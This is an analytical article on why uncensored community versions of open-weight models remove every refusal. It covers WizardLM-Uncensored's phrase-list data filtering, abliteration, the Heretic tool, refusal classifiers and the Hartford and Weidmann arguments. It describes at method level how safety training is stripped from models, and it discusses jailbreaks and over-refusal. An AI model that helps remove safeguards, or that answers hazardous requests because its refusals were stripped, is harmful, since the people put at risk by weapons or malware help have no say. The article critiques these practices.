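# Why uncensored community versions of open AI models remove all refusals rather than selected ones

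## What a refusal is and how a published model loses it

An uncensored model is an AI language model that somebody has altered so that it refuses fewer requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, as when a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model says it cannot help. Uncensored models nearly always start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. A company such as Meta or Alibaba releases the model with its refusals in place. A hobbyist then downloads it, removes the refusals and uploads the altered version for anyone to use.

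Most of this exchange happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models whose tags advertise the removal of safeguards. Almost none of these models removes only the refusals that users commonly argue about, such as those for erotica or political opinion, while keeping those for weapons and malware.

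### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues the text it is given. It doesn't consistently help with requests or decline them. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

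Developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. The result is a fine-tune. The dataset is usually an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with the answers a good assistant would give. Most pairs show ordinary help, such as a question about photosynthesis with an explanation, or a clumsy paragraph with a better one. Some pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. After training on enough of both, the model answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones, including many that were not in the dataset.

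The next stage is preference training, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training makes outputs like the ones they favoured more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on these judgements and use it to guide the training. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that adjusts the weights from the judgements without a reward model. If the judges prefer a refusal to a working recipe for a poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also collect trick prompts that have got past a model and train it to refuse those too.

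This procedure stores the tendency to refuse in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a list of forbidden topics that someone could later edit. Because the tendency comes from examples and the opinions of many judges, the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers is unclear. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a piece by the American broadcaster NPR, describes the result at the large AI companies, where some harmful requests get through while users complain that the chatbot refuses innocuous ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. The standard example is a programmer who asks how to kill a process, meaning stop a running program, and gets a warning about violence.

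### What publishing the weights allows

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can put filters in front of the model, watch for misuse and change the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

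Developers give up that control when they publish a model's weights, and much of the benefit of publishing comes from this. Anyone can download, study, alter and share an open-weight model, or run it on a private machine so confidential documents never leave the building. People adapt these models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

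A user can remove the safeguards by the same means. External filters can simply be left switched off. Refusals in the weights are a little harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues judge that even training methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders tested them. Removal is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a large model for under 200 dollars.

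Altering weights differs from jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that an unaltered model answers something it would otherwise refuse, for example by phrasing the request as a poem or a role-play. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models, but they take some ingenuity, the user has to repeat them in each new conversation, and the developer may train the next version to resist them. An altered model answers the plain request for every user on every copy, and the original developer cannot push a fix to it.

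A model in its original form can require more memory than a home computer has, so volunteers quantize it, storing each weight at lower precision (for example, 4 bits instead of 16). This loses some quality but makes the file small enough to run on a laptop. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, found an average of 2.4 quantized copies for each uncensored original. These copies stay in circulation even if the original is deleted. They also behave largely as the original does, so its maker's decision about which refusals to remove affects everyone who uses a copy.

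Makers remove refusals by two main routes.

One way to remove refusals is through the training data. The maker deletes the pairs in which the assistant declines from an instruction dataset and fine-tunes a model on the rest, so that it learns only from examples of answering.

The other is abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) along which the prompts it refuses differ, on average, from the prompts it answers. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) calls abliteration the standard recipe behind popular uncensored models.

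Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge of the forbidden subject. Most of what an uncensored model can explain about explosives comes from pre-training, and a developer can try to limit that knowledge in advance. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering the pre-training text significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, though another attempt, applied to gpt-oss, was ineffective. A model that lacks the knowledge may stop refusing and still have little useful to say.

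### Hazard refusals and contested refusals

A hazard refusal is a refusal to help with something seriously harmful, such as weapons or malware. Michigan Public gives three examples of requests that popular chatbots usually refuse: how to make explosives from household items, how to make methamphetamine, and how to plan a school shooting. A person can think chatbots are far too cautious and still want them to refuse all three.

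A refusal is contested when the requested content is lawful and reasonable people disagree about whether the model should refuse it. For example, a novelist might ask for an explicit love scene between two adults, or a horror writer for a torture scene that does not cut away at the worst moment. Someone whose uncle is terminally ill and in a coma might ask what to say about euthanasia because the family is divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the uncle's case to show that people disagree about the correct response, and it mentions refusing controversial requests as one way developers can handle such disagreement. Contested refusals differ from over-refusals, which the developer itself would call mistakes, such as refusing to answer the programmer's question about killing a process. The developer may well have intended the chatbot to refuse the love scene, and people disagree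 about whether that was the right decision.

Some requests are hard for a model to judge because it has little beyond the wording to go on, and legitimate users and attackers may use the same words. A public health student and an attacker both have good reason to ask about the key weaknesses of a country's plans for responding to a biological attack. A security engineer may ask for code that exploits a known flaw in the company's own software, which is routine work, but the same code would break into somebody else's system. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether developers can limit offensive hacking ability by filtering data at all, because it is so closely intertwined with defensive security.

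Anyone who wanted to remove refusals on only one side of the line would have to decide what to do with these borderline cases. That is difficult, but a maker can still tell the love scene from the household explosive.

### The missing middle option

Selective removal means removing some kinds of refusal while deliberately keeping others. A model altered this way would write love scenes and torture scenes but still decline to explain how to make explosives. That would seem to be enough for many users, because they object only to contested refusals.

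The number of such users is uncertain because the models run on private computers that don't report their use, so the evidence comes from what people say and build in public. Michigan Public found several accounts on the social network X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography, and a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Of all the applications, 25% were malicious by design, built for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the other 75% were classed as ambiguous, which doesn't mean they were harmless. A language model did the sorting, and no human checked its accuracy. These rough figures are consistent with there being many users who have no use for help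 with weapons.

Yet the releases drop both kinds of refusal. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes thousands of altered models on Hugging Face as variants with every safety guardrail deliberately removed. "Every" and "all" describe the aim, but some refusals survive in practice. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation, criminal instruction and ways to evade regulation. Their compliance rate, the share of requests a model answers instead of refusing, averaged 80.0%, against 19.2% for unmodified models. Most of these requests concern hazards, so the increase shows that modification does remove hazard refusals, even though about one request in five still went unanswered. These remaining refusals do not make the removal selective, because that would require someone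 to have kept them on purpose.

Five reasons might explain why uncensored versions remove all refusals, and more than one may apply to the same release. First, if an instruction dataset does not mark which refusals concern weapons and which concern sex, deleting all of them is far less work than sorting them. Second, an edit aimed at something that many refusals share will weaken them together, and software now performs that edit for people who could not do it by hand. Third, makers who reject AI companies' authority to decide what is acceptable have little reason to keep half of those companies' decisions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool called Heretic, objected in the Michigan Public piece that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable. Fourth, users disagree about which refusals are objectionable, and a release with none left can serve them all. Fifth,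 makers who count the remaining refusals without recording their topics can neither aim for a selective result nor notice one.

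## WizardLM-Uncensored: filtering refusals out of the training data

By the spring of 2023, anyone could download an open chat model such as Alpaca, Vicuna or WizardLM. Their developers had fine-tuned a base model, often Meta's LLaMA, on answers that ChatGPT had written, and the resulting models refused many of the requests that ChatGPT refused. Eric Hartford, an independent developer of open models, traced the refusals to ChatGPT's answers in his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*. He also explained how he had removed the refusals to make WizardLM-Uncensored.

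### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

Language models wrote almost all of WizardLM's training data. Its developers began with 52,000 instructions that an earlier project had generated from 175 human-written examples. They had ChatGPT rewrite these over four rounds, producing 250,000 instructions, and write the answers. Hartford worked from a file of 70,000 instruction-answer pairs. Wherever ChatGPT had declined to answer, the file included its refusal as the answer for the model to learn.

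WizardLM therefore picked up OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse, along with ChatGPT's mistakes. Hartford's example of an inherited refusal is ChatGPT's over-refusal of a puzzle in which a spy has to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. ChatGPT replied that it could not assist with illegal or unethical activities, including espionage.

Hartford deleted the refusals from the training data, along with answers he considered biased, and trained a new model on the rest. He started from the LLaMA base model, which had not been through WizardLM's training, rather than editing WizardLM itself. He then repeated the WizardLM team's procedure as closely as he could with the smaller dataset. The smallest version took about 26 hours to train on four rented processors. Because he changed little except the data, any difference in refusals between the two models should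 come mainly from the deleted examples.

To find those rows, Hartford adapted a script that someone else had written for Vicuna's training data. Some users already wanted this kind of filtering. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Uncensored*, one user called the Vicuna data "totally woke" and was glad that someone had filtered it. Hartford tested his own model with a request for obscene insults, which ChatGPT had declined. The request was fairly mild and people disagree about whether models should refuse it, but the script did not distinguish refusals to write insults from refusals to help with explosives.

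### What the filter deleted

Another programmer left the best record of what went missing. In May 2023 Simon Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, loaded the original and the filtered file into a database and looked for instructions that appeared only in the original. He found that 15,026 of the 70,000 rows had gone, about 21%, which left 54,974. (The smaller file has "unfiltered" in its name, which Willison found confusing.)

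Willison then read random samples of the deleted rows and soon found some that looked like they had been deleted by accident. One instruction asked for the most frequent digit in a text but didn't include the text. ChatGPT had apologised and asked the user to provide it. This was the right answer and a useful one for a model to learn from. Willison wondered whether the filter was dropping every answer that contained the word "sorry".

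The script that filtered WizardLM-Uncensored's training data contained a long list of strings and dropped any row that matched one. Some strings are typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry," and "I cannot assist", and others of the assistant introducing itself, such as "I am an AI" and "my purpose". The list also included "respectful" and "morally", which appear in many answers that aren't refusals. It even included "I am an", so the script would also have dropped a cover letter that began "I am an experienced nurse".

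Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 15,026 deleted rows were real refusals, but the file sizes provide some evidence. Willison's file of deleted rows came to 34 megabytes, or roughly 2,260 bytes a row, about 30% more than the average of about 1,730 bytes for the rows that survived. Refusals tend to be short, so if the filter had caught little else, the deleted rows should have been shorter than the others. A long answer is more likely to contain a listed phrase somewhere, which suggests that the filter removed many complete answers because of a passing remark. This evidence is inconclusive because the figures include the instructions as well as the answers.

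The list also held politically loaded words. A version of the script on Hugging Face, which has the strings Willison quotes in the same order, includes "feminism", "transgender", "communist", "capitalism", "diversity" and "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards in business). These words fit Hartford's aim of removing biased answers, but the script couldn't distinguish a biased answer from a neutral one. It would delete a plain account of how capitalism replaced feudalism as well as a lecture about capitalism. Because the list includes "bias", it would also delete an explanation of the bias term in a neural network.

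A reader raised the same problem in the comments under Hartford's post. The reader wrote that refusals were fairly easy to spot, but asked how anyone would identify a biased answer automatically and whether the filter would just add a bias in some other direction. The page shows no reply from Hartford.

Other makers filtered their data in much the same way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models on Hugging Face, found eight filtering scripts behind 12 refusal-filtered datasets. All eight searched for keywords, with 227 phrases between them.

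### Six rows through the filter

The six imaginary rows in the table show why this method cannot be selective. The phrase filter uses only two of the strings that Willison listed, "I'm sorry," and "respectful". The last column gives the result that a maker who objected only to contested refusals would want.

| Request | Answer in the dataset | Phrase filter | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Drops the row | Keeps the row |
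| An erotic scene between two adults | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Drops the row | Drops the row |
| A joke about a politician | "A joke like that would not be respectful." | Drops the row | Drops the row |
| The most common word in a text that the user forgot to paste | "I'm sorry, I don't see a text. Could you paste it?" | Drops the row | Keeps the row |
| How plants make food | An explanation of photosynthesis | Keeps the row | Keeps the row |
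| Advice for a job interview | "Arrive early, be respectful and ask questions." | Drops the row | Keeps the row |

The phrase filter keeps one row in six. The rows for the bomb and the erotic scene have different requests but identical answers. The script compares only the answers with its list, so it treats both rows the same way.

A refusal can also stay in the dataset by chance because of its wording. If ChatGPT had answered the bomb request with "No, that could kill someone", neither string would have matched, and the model would have been retrained on a refusal that nobody had chosen to keep.

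Deleting only the apologies that contain a subject word, such as "explicit", would work for just some rows, because many refusals name no subject and others name several. When Hartford asked ChatGPT for insults, it replied that its guidelines ruled out "harmful, offensive, or explicit content". A search for "explicit" would wrongly count that refusal as one about erotica. ChatGPT could have given the same stock sentence to someone asking about explosives, and the filter would then have deleted a refusal to help with something dangerous.

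The fourth row also matters because the refusals in a training dataset strongly affect how often a model makes things up, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes refusals where the model should not comply from those where it cannot, for example because information is missing. A filter that deletes every apology also deletes the examples in which an assistant admits that it can't answer. With fewer of those, the new model may be more inclined to make up an answer when asked for the most common word in a text it has never seen.

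### What a selective filter would need

A selective filter needs a label for the subject of each request. Each row in the WizardLM file had an instruction and an output but no field for the subject, so somebody would have had to add one. At ten seconds a row, one person would need about 42 hours to sort only the 15,026 rows that the phrase filter had already picked out. That is tedious but feasible for a volunteer, and longer than Hartford's smallest training run. The phrase filter needed no labels, and most of its list already existed.

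Research on refusals suggests that sorting them would be messy. Von Recum and his co-authors set up 16 categories of refusal and had one annotator label more than 8,600 examples. Four annotators independently labelled another 500. The same answer could belong to several categories. Annotators could also disagree about whether an answer was a refusal at all, so the researchers defined a refusal as an answer that a sufficient share of annotators judged to be one.

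Besides labels, the maker needs a policy on which categories the model should keep refusing, and ready-made categories may not fit that policy. For example, von Recum and colleagues describe BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 questions and answers that people sorted into 14 kinds of harm. Its separate categories for sexual content and controversial politics would suit a selective filter, but it puts drug abuse, weapons and banned substances in one category. A maker who wanted a model to talk frankly about cannabis but still refuse to explain explosives would have to split that category by hand.

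Then somebody has to judge the requests that fall between categories. Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a character builds a bomb in a kitchen. The maker wants to allow dark fiction, but a full answer might contain working instructions, which the maker doesn't want to allow. Whoever sorts the rows has to decide how much chemical detail is acceptable. Von Recum and colleagues identify and classify refusals but leave aside which requests a model ought to refuse, because the answer can vary with culture, law and personal outlook.

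Hartford also left such decisions to other people. On the model card (the description page) for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, he presented the model as a starting point without built-in alignment, meaning training that instils particular values. Others could then add alignment "of any sort" separately. In principle, this allows selective removal in two steps: one person removes all the refusals, and another restores some of them. A group that wanted a model to write erotica but not help with weapons could add only the weapons refusals. Hartford did only the first step, however, and he warned on the card that an uncensored model has no guardrails. Anyone who used the model without further training got no refusals of hazardous requests from its instruction data, except any that the filter had missed.

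### Hartford's definition of "uncensored"

Some users took "uncensored" as a promise that a model would answer anything. In a Hugging Face discussion called *Model is not uncensored*, one of them complained about a later Hartford model, from his Dolphin series, built on the base model Mistral 7B. When the user asked how to make methamphetamine, the model replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for anyone struggling with addiction.

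Hartford answered that the user had misunderstood the term "uncensored", which meant that the instruction dataset contained no refusals. The base model had its own bias, which he said he could not undo. He said he was not training the model to be either censored or uncensored. Training it to be uncensored would require giving it many examples of unethical answers, "a step I am unwilling to take". The model card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, another retrained WizardLM, similarly attributes "inherent ethical beliefs" to LLaMA and concludes that no model is truly uncensored.

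The user reasonably objected that the raw Mistral model would continue any text. Hartford confirmed that he had trained from this raw version, so the refusal could not have come from Mistral's own assistant training. A base model can continue any text and still produce a refusal after fine-tuning. Its pre-training text includes many warnings about drugs. It will continue a drug recipe if the page so far looks like one, but once fine-tuning has trained it to answer questions as a helpful assistant, a warning may be the most likely reply to this question, even if the fine-tuning data contained no warnings. This is one plausible explanation, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

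Hartford's definition describes the data, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. It also depends on how well the filter recognises a refusal. Lin and colleagues checked 500 answers from each of ten datasets and found no refusals in the one its makers had filtered, compared with an average of 58 in seven ordinary datasets. But they searched for 227 phrases taken from the filtering scripts. A dataset that had been through such a script would do well on this test, and both the script and the check would miss a refusal in unusual words.

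Deleting refusals from the dataset doesn't let the maker choose which requests the model will refuse. Fine-tuning makes the answers in the dataset more likely, and a deleted answer has no effect in either direction. Deletion therefore can't teach the model that refusing was wrong, or that it was wrong for a request for an erotic scene but right for a request about bombs. After filtering, the dataset contains tens of thousands of requests followed by help and almost none followed by a refusal. The model may extend that pattern to requests about bombs, or the base model's existing tendencies may prevent this.

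To deliberately keep refusals of hazardous requests, a maker would have to leave examples of them in the training data. The data would probably also need examples of contested requests being answered properly. If it contained fifty refusals about weapons and nothing about sex, the model might well decline to write an erotic scene too. Hartford's method deletes refusals of both hazardous and contested requests and adds no new examples.

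The refusals that remain in uncensored models do not match what many users would want refused. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 uncensored models, made by several methods including fine-tuning and abliteration. The models answered 89% of the prompts about malware but only 40% of those about adult content, the reverse of what a maker who wanted selective removal would hope for. The figures are rough because each category had only five prompts and the researchers again detected refusals by matching phrases. An explicit scene that happened to include a listed phrase would have counted as a refusal.

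### From phrase lists to classifiers

Hobbyists still filter refusals out of training data, though the method has become less popular. A 10a Labs survey that ran to March 2026 included among its notable makers one established Hugging Face producer who had worked this way since January 2024. People who used the method published an average of 2.1 models each, compared with 4.6 for users of Heretic, the automated removal tool. Heretic accounted for 54% of new uncensored originals in the first quarter of 2026. Filtering requires a dataset and a training run, whereas Heretic works directly on a finished model. The exact share of filtered models is unknown because 21% of all the originals had no indication of how they were made.

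Some makers also trained their models on harmful answers, which Hartford had refused to do. Lin and colleagues linked 183 models to datasets without refusals and 454 to datasets that contain harmful answers. The second group learns from examples of complying with harmful requests, which a filtered dataset doesn't deliberately include. More recently, Dolphin's *dphn x1 trinity nano* argues that fine-tuning on compliant answers isn't enough, because a model's earlier tendencies can return.

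The filters have improved. In 2025 the AI developer Nous Research published the *Minos Refusal Classifier*, a small model that takes a request and its answer and estimates whether the answer is a refusal. Nous Research trained it on 387,134 examples and uses it to keep refusals out of the synthetic answers the company generates. Such a classifier should be able to recognise that advice to be respectful at an interview is not a refusal, so it would probably keep many of the rows that a phrase list deletes.

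Minos still has only two outputs, refusal and non-refusal. Nous Research defines a refusal as declining for safety, ethical or capability reasons, and all three get the same label. In its published examples, Minos classifies two answers as refusals, one declining to explain bomb-making (98.5% confidence) and one declining to write a story that glorifies violence (96.1%). These scores measure confidence that the answer declines and don't measure the danger of the request, so a maker couldn't use a higher threshold to separate refusals of dangerous requests from other refusals.

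Another hobbyist tool, *Refusal Classifier* by the Hugging Face user natong19, flags disclaimers, moralising and unsolicited advice as well as refusals. If a user asks for a story and the assistant agrees but promises to keep things "positive and respectful", the classifier counts the reply as a refusal. On a test set of 5,800 answers, labelled largely by other classifiers and language models, it was right 99.1% of the time, and Minos 96.2%. natong19 remarks that the classifiers' makers may have different ideas of what a refusal is. Greater accuracy makes the removal more thorough but not more selective, because the classifier still doesn't identify the subject of the request.

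Hartford's later work comes closer to what a selective filter would need. His QuixiAI account offers several large public datasets, one with about three million rows, which he has labelled so that others can filter them as they like. A person doesn't have to read every row to do such labelling. In the credits for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Cognitive Computations thanks a sponsor for the computing service that ran the data labelling. Where the labels record the subject of a request, a maker can drop one group of refusals and keep another with very little effort, but still has to decide which group to keep.

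## Hartford and Weidmann: the argument that refusals are censorship

Hartford and Weidmann both thought that the person who runs a model should decide what it refuses. Hartford gave his reasons in 2023, in a post explaining how he had filtered WizardLM's training data. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, gave his in interviews and in messages to other developers before his death in November 2026. Some of their arguments concern only contested refusals, but others apply to every refusal, including a refusal to help with a bomb, and would give someone making an uncensored version a reason to remove them all.

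### Whether a refusal is censorship

Heretic's website advertises automatic "censorship removal". In a Hacker News discussion of the tool, one commenter objected to the word "censorship" because a language model isn't a person and has no freedom of speech to lose. Another replied that the freedom belongs to the model's user, since freedom of speech includes the freedom to listen and to look for information.

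That is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much a refusal keeps the user from learning. Several people in the discussion defended uncensored models by arguing that the information is already public. One said that an introductory chemistry course teaches more dangerous things than anything a model refuses to explain. If so, there is less reason for the model to refuse, but also less reason to call the refusal censorship, because the user can easily find the information elsewhere. The censorship complaint becomes more serious as people come to depend on AI for information. Another Hacker News user compared AI to cars and credit cards, and asked whether people could still live without it once everyone else had adopted it.

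Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, two researchers in Munich, make a more careful version of the complaint in *The other side of AI safety*, an article from Ludwig Maximilian University. They argue that the methods that block dangerous content can also block legitimate information. For example, a developer can remove material from the training data or use human feedback to steer a model away from a subject. Either method would work on information about a government scandal as well as on information about nerve agents. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) adds that people who decide what models may say gain influence over what a society knows.

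*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* looked for this kind of influence by asking 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. It classes refusals and error messages as hard censorship, and answers that omit or play down key facts as soft censorship. The researchers found both, but removing refusals would address only the hard kind. If a model describes a minister's career but leaves out the corruption trial, a filter that looks for refusals would keep that answer in the dataset.

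This research gives people good reason to worry about who controls political refusals, which are contested, but no reason to want a model that helps with weapons.

### A model for every culture

Hartford's first argument was that one country's values shouldn't shape everyone's models. The open chat models of 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's answers, which Hartford thought followed American law and popular culture and had a progressive political bias. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that there is no "one true correct alignment".

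The argument is a good objection to one company's rules spreading to every open model. But the groups Hartford listed would presumably want models with their own rules, and some would want more refusals than ChatGPT had. A religious school, for example, might want a homework helper that declines to write erotica or give betting tips, so a model with no refusals would suit it worse than ChatGPT did.

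These groups also agree on many things. Hartford didn't name a culture whose values call for a model to help with explosives, and it would be hard to find one. On its own, the argument supports a range of models, each with different refusals removed or added. To justify removing all refusals, Hartford relied on his fourth argument, that people can only build such models on top of one that has no alignment.

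### Novels, erotica and curiosity

Hartford's second argument was that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. His example was a novelist writing scenes of rape, torture and murder like those in *Game of Thrones*, which many models would refuse to help with. He also defended erotic role-play as a legal use of a model, whether or not other people approve of it. People disagree about whether models should refuse these two kinds of request, and removing only those refusals would solve the problem completely.

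Hartford's third example was someone who is simply curious about how a bomb is built, which he considered completely different from building one. He added that the knowledge itself is not illegal. That claim is too broad, because in Britain, for instance, it is an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

The argument also has a practical problem, because a model that gives a curious person working instructions for a bomb will give them to a bomber who types the same question. The curious person loses something when the model refuses, but probably not much. A model could refuse to provide a recipe and still explain why some explosives are unstable or how investigators trace them, which would satisfy most people's curiosity.

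People who worry about uncensored models have given better examples of how such models can be useful. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR in the piece published by Michigan Public that models without guardrails can help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, said that police may use one to simulate terrorist attacks. A model that still refused hazardous requests might be useless for this work.

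So the argument from legitimate work supports removing hazard refusals for some users, but gives less support to publishing the altered model for everyone. A police force could alter its own copy of an open-weight model, or a developer could give it restricted access to a model without those refusals. A novelist has no special standing and depends on publicly available models, but seldom needs the hazardous answers.

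### The owner's computer

The third argument was about ownership. Hartford said, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He argued that his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, and he saw no reason for an AI on his own machine to decide whether to answer him. Heretic's website carries a similar promise that altered models will always follow the user's instructions.

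Unlike the first two arguments, this one applies to every refusal, because Hartford objected to the model arguing with him at all, whatever the request. Someone who accepts this view would find a model that refuses only to discuss explosives less annoying than ChatGPT, but would still think it should not refuse. One Hacker News user held an extreme version of this position, writing that AI "must answer any prompt without hesitation", or "we lose everything". Another user asked how that followed and got no explanation.

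Owners face legal limits even on ordinary machines. Many countries forbid car owners to remove the catalytic converter, because other people breathe the exhaust. A model's refusal to write a love scene mainly affects the person who asked, while its refusal to help with a bomb is meant to protect other people, who have no say in what the owner does with the computer.

The argument also concerns what owners may do with their own copies, whereas Hartford and the users of Heretic publish altered models for strangers. A publisher could remove only some refusals without violating anyone's ownership, since each user would still be free to remove the rest. That would have been hard for someone without technical skill in 2023, but it took little effort by 2026. Financial Times reporters, whose investigation appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*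 (2026), used Heretic to strip the safeguards from a well-known model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

Hartford didn't think every AI system should answer everything. In the same post he wrote that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services to resist controversial and dangerous questions. He said that spreading instructions for bombs and methamphetamine was not a worthy goal, and that alignment also gives the company running the service political and legal protection. But he thought a model on a private computer should refuse neither controversial nor dangerous questions, so he drew the line by who runs the model rather than by the subject of the request.

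However, the same model file can run on a personal computer or behind a public website. The Hugging Face page for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, one of the models Hartford released in 2023, lists 44 Spaces that use it. Spaces are applications that people host on the site, often for anyone to try. Some of these may only be test pages, and some may have their own filters. But the weights are the same everywhere, so a model without refusals will comply as readily on a public website as on Hartford's own computer unless the website's operator adds safeguards.

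### Starting from an unaligned model

Hartford's fourth argument was about adding values to a model separately, which he called "composable alignment". He wrote that people "must start with" an unaligned model, because otherwise they would have nothing to build on. The model card suggests adding the values with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that somebody trains separately and attaches to the model.

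Suppose a religious school and a club of horror writers both download the blank model. The school adds refusals for erotica and weapons, while the club adds them only for weapons. Each gets a model that suits it without having to accept the other's rules or OpenAI's. If things worked out this way, removing every refusal would be a sensible first step in making selective models.

"Must" is too strong, because people can fine-tune a model that already has refusals and change some of them. The old behavior may persist, though, which is a fair reason to prefer a clean start. In the example, both groups had to add the same weapons refusals, as would most other groups that wanted any refusals. A starting model that kept those refusals and dropped the contested ones would have saved them this work. Hartford could answer that somebody would then have to decide which refusals to keep, and that a police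 force simulating attacks would want none of them. His case for a completely blank model depends on that answer, since the school and the writers don't need one.

Hartford's composable alignment also can't serve every purpose of refusals, because it restricts only people who choose the restrictions. A school can use it to protect its pupils, but a person planning an attack will not attach the weapons refusals.

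How often anyone carries out the second stage, adding alignment back, is hard to find out. The card for the 30B model describes how alignment could be added but doesn't link to a finished add-on. The quantized copies in circulation suggest that many people pass the models on unchanged. But a business that restored some refusals for its own customers would have no need to publish the result, so the users Hartford had in mind would tend not to show up on public pages.

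Whether anyone adds refusals back to an uncensored model probably depends more on incentives than on technical difficulty. Someone who picked a model because it doesn't refuse has little reason to train it to refuse. The operator of a public service does have a reason, which is the legal and political protection that Hartford mentioned. Some of the training data is also available, since anyone can recover the refusals deleted from WizardLM's data by comparing the original and filtered files. But somebody would still have to sort those refusals by subject, so composable alignment postpones the labelling that a selective filter needs and leaves it to someone else.

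### Weidmann on power

Weidmann cared less about adding values back than about who set them. He told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that a few companies' decisions about what is acceptable had created "a stifling intellectual climate". The Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) that he believed users should set the limits for themselves. In his last message to Heretic's developers, he warned that AI would increasingly shape how people see the world, which would make control over models a question of freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech.

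This is a serious concern, and it is mostly about contested refusals. A company can influence what people think of a war or an election by having its model refuse political questions, but it gains very little such influence by having the model refuse to explain how to make a poison.

Weidmann's other argument does apply to hazard refusals. He told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structure forever". An AI company can run its own models without safeguards, and a government may be able to get such access. Some of the abilities that hazard refusals restrict, such as breaking into computer systems, are sources of power. By this reasoning, selective removal that allowed help with erotica and political satire but not with hacking would give the public the less important freedoms and leave the balance of power much as it was.

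It is less clear whether total removal would improve the balance. A fraudster gets the same model as a dissident, and a large company has far more computing power and staff to use it. Security researchers told NPR that companies screening their software with the most advanced closed models may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. That is reassuring about attacks, but it also means that free access to weaker models doesn't remove the advantage Weidmann was worried about. The argument is strongest for defensive uses, where an ordinary programmer needs to know how an attack works to prevent it. It is weak for biological weapons, because ordinary people don't become freer when more people can make them.

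Hartford's and Weidmann's arguments don't prove what motivated them, let alone the many people who have used their methods. One commenter under Hartford's post said his talk of justice was a cover for wanting erotic role-play. If that were the typical motive, the typical maker would have no personal use for removing refusals of dangerous requests. Hartford had also chosen a method that deleted every kind of refusal, so his arguments may partly justify a result he was going to get anyway.

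### Responsibility and the knife

Hartford used his model cards to place the blame for any harm on users in advance. On the card for the 30B model, he told them that they were responsible for anything they did with it, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car. He also told them that publishing something the model had written was the same as publishing it themselves, and that they could not blame the model. Weidmann took a similar view when NPR asked him about criminals, calling their use of AI models "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

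A maker who believes this has little reason to keep some refusals and remove others. Keeping those about weapons, for example, might take days of sorting and then draw complaints from users who expected an "uncensored" model to have no refusals. The benefit is that the model might not help with an attack. A maker who feels partly responsible for such an attack will weigh that benefit against the work, but one who thinks the attacker is wholly responsible can ignore it, and then even an hour of sorting seems wasted.

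Keeping some refusals could make the maker's position more awkward. Someone who keeps the refusals about weapons but removes those about fraud appears to have judged that helping with fraud is acceptable, and people can reasonably question that judgement if the model helps a fraudster. Removing everything is also a choice, but a maker who does so can say they didn't judge which requests were acceptable.

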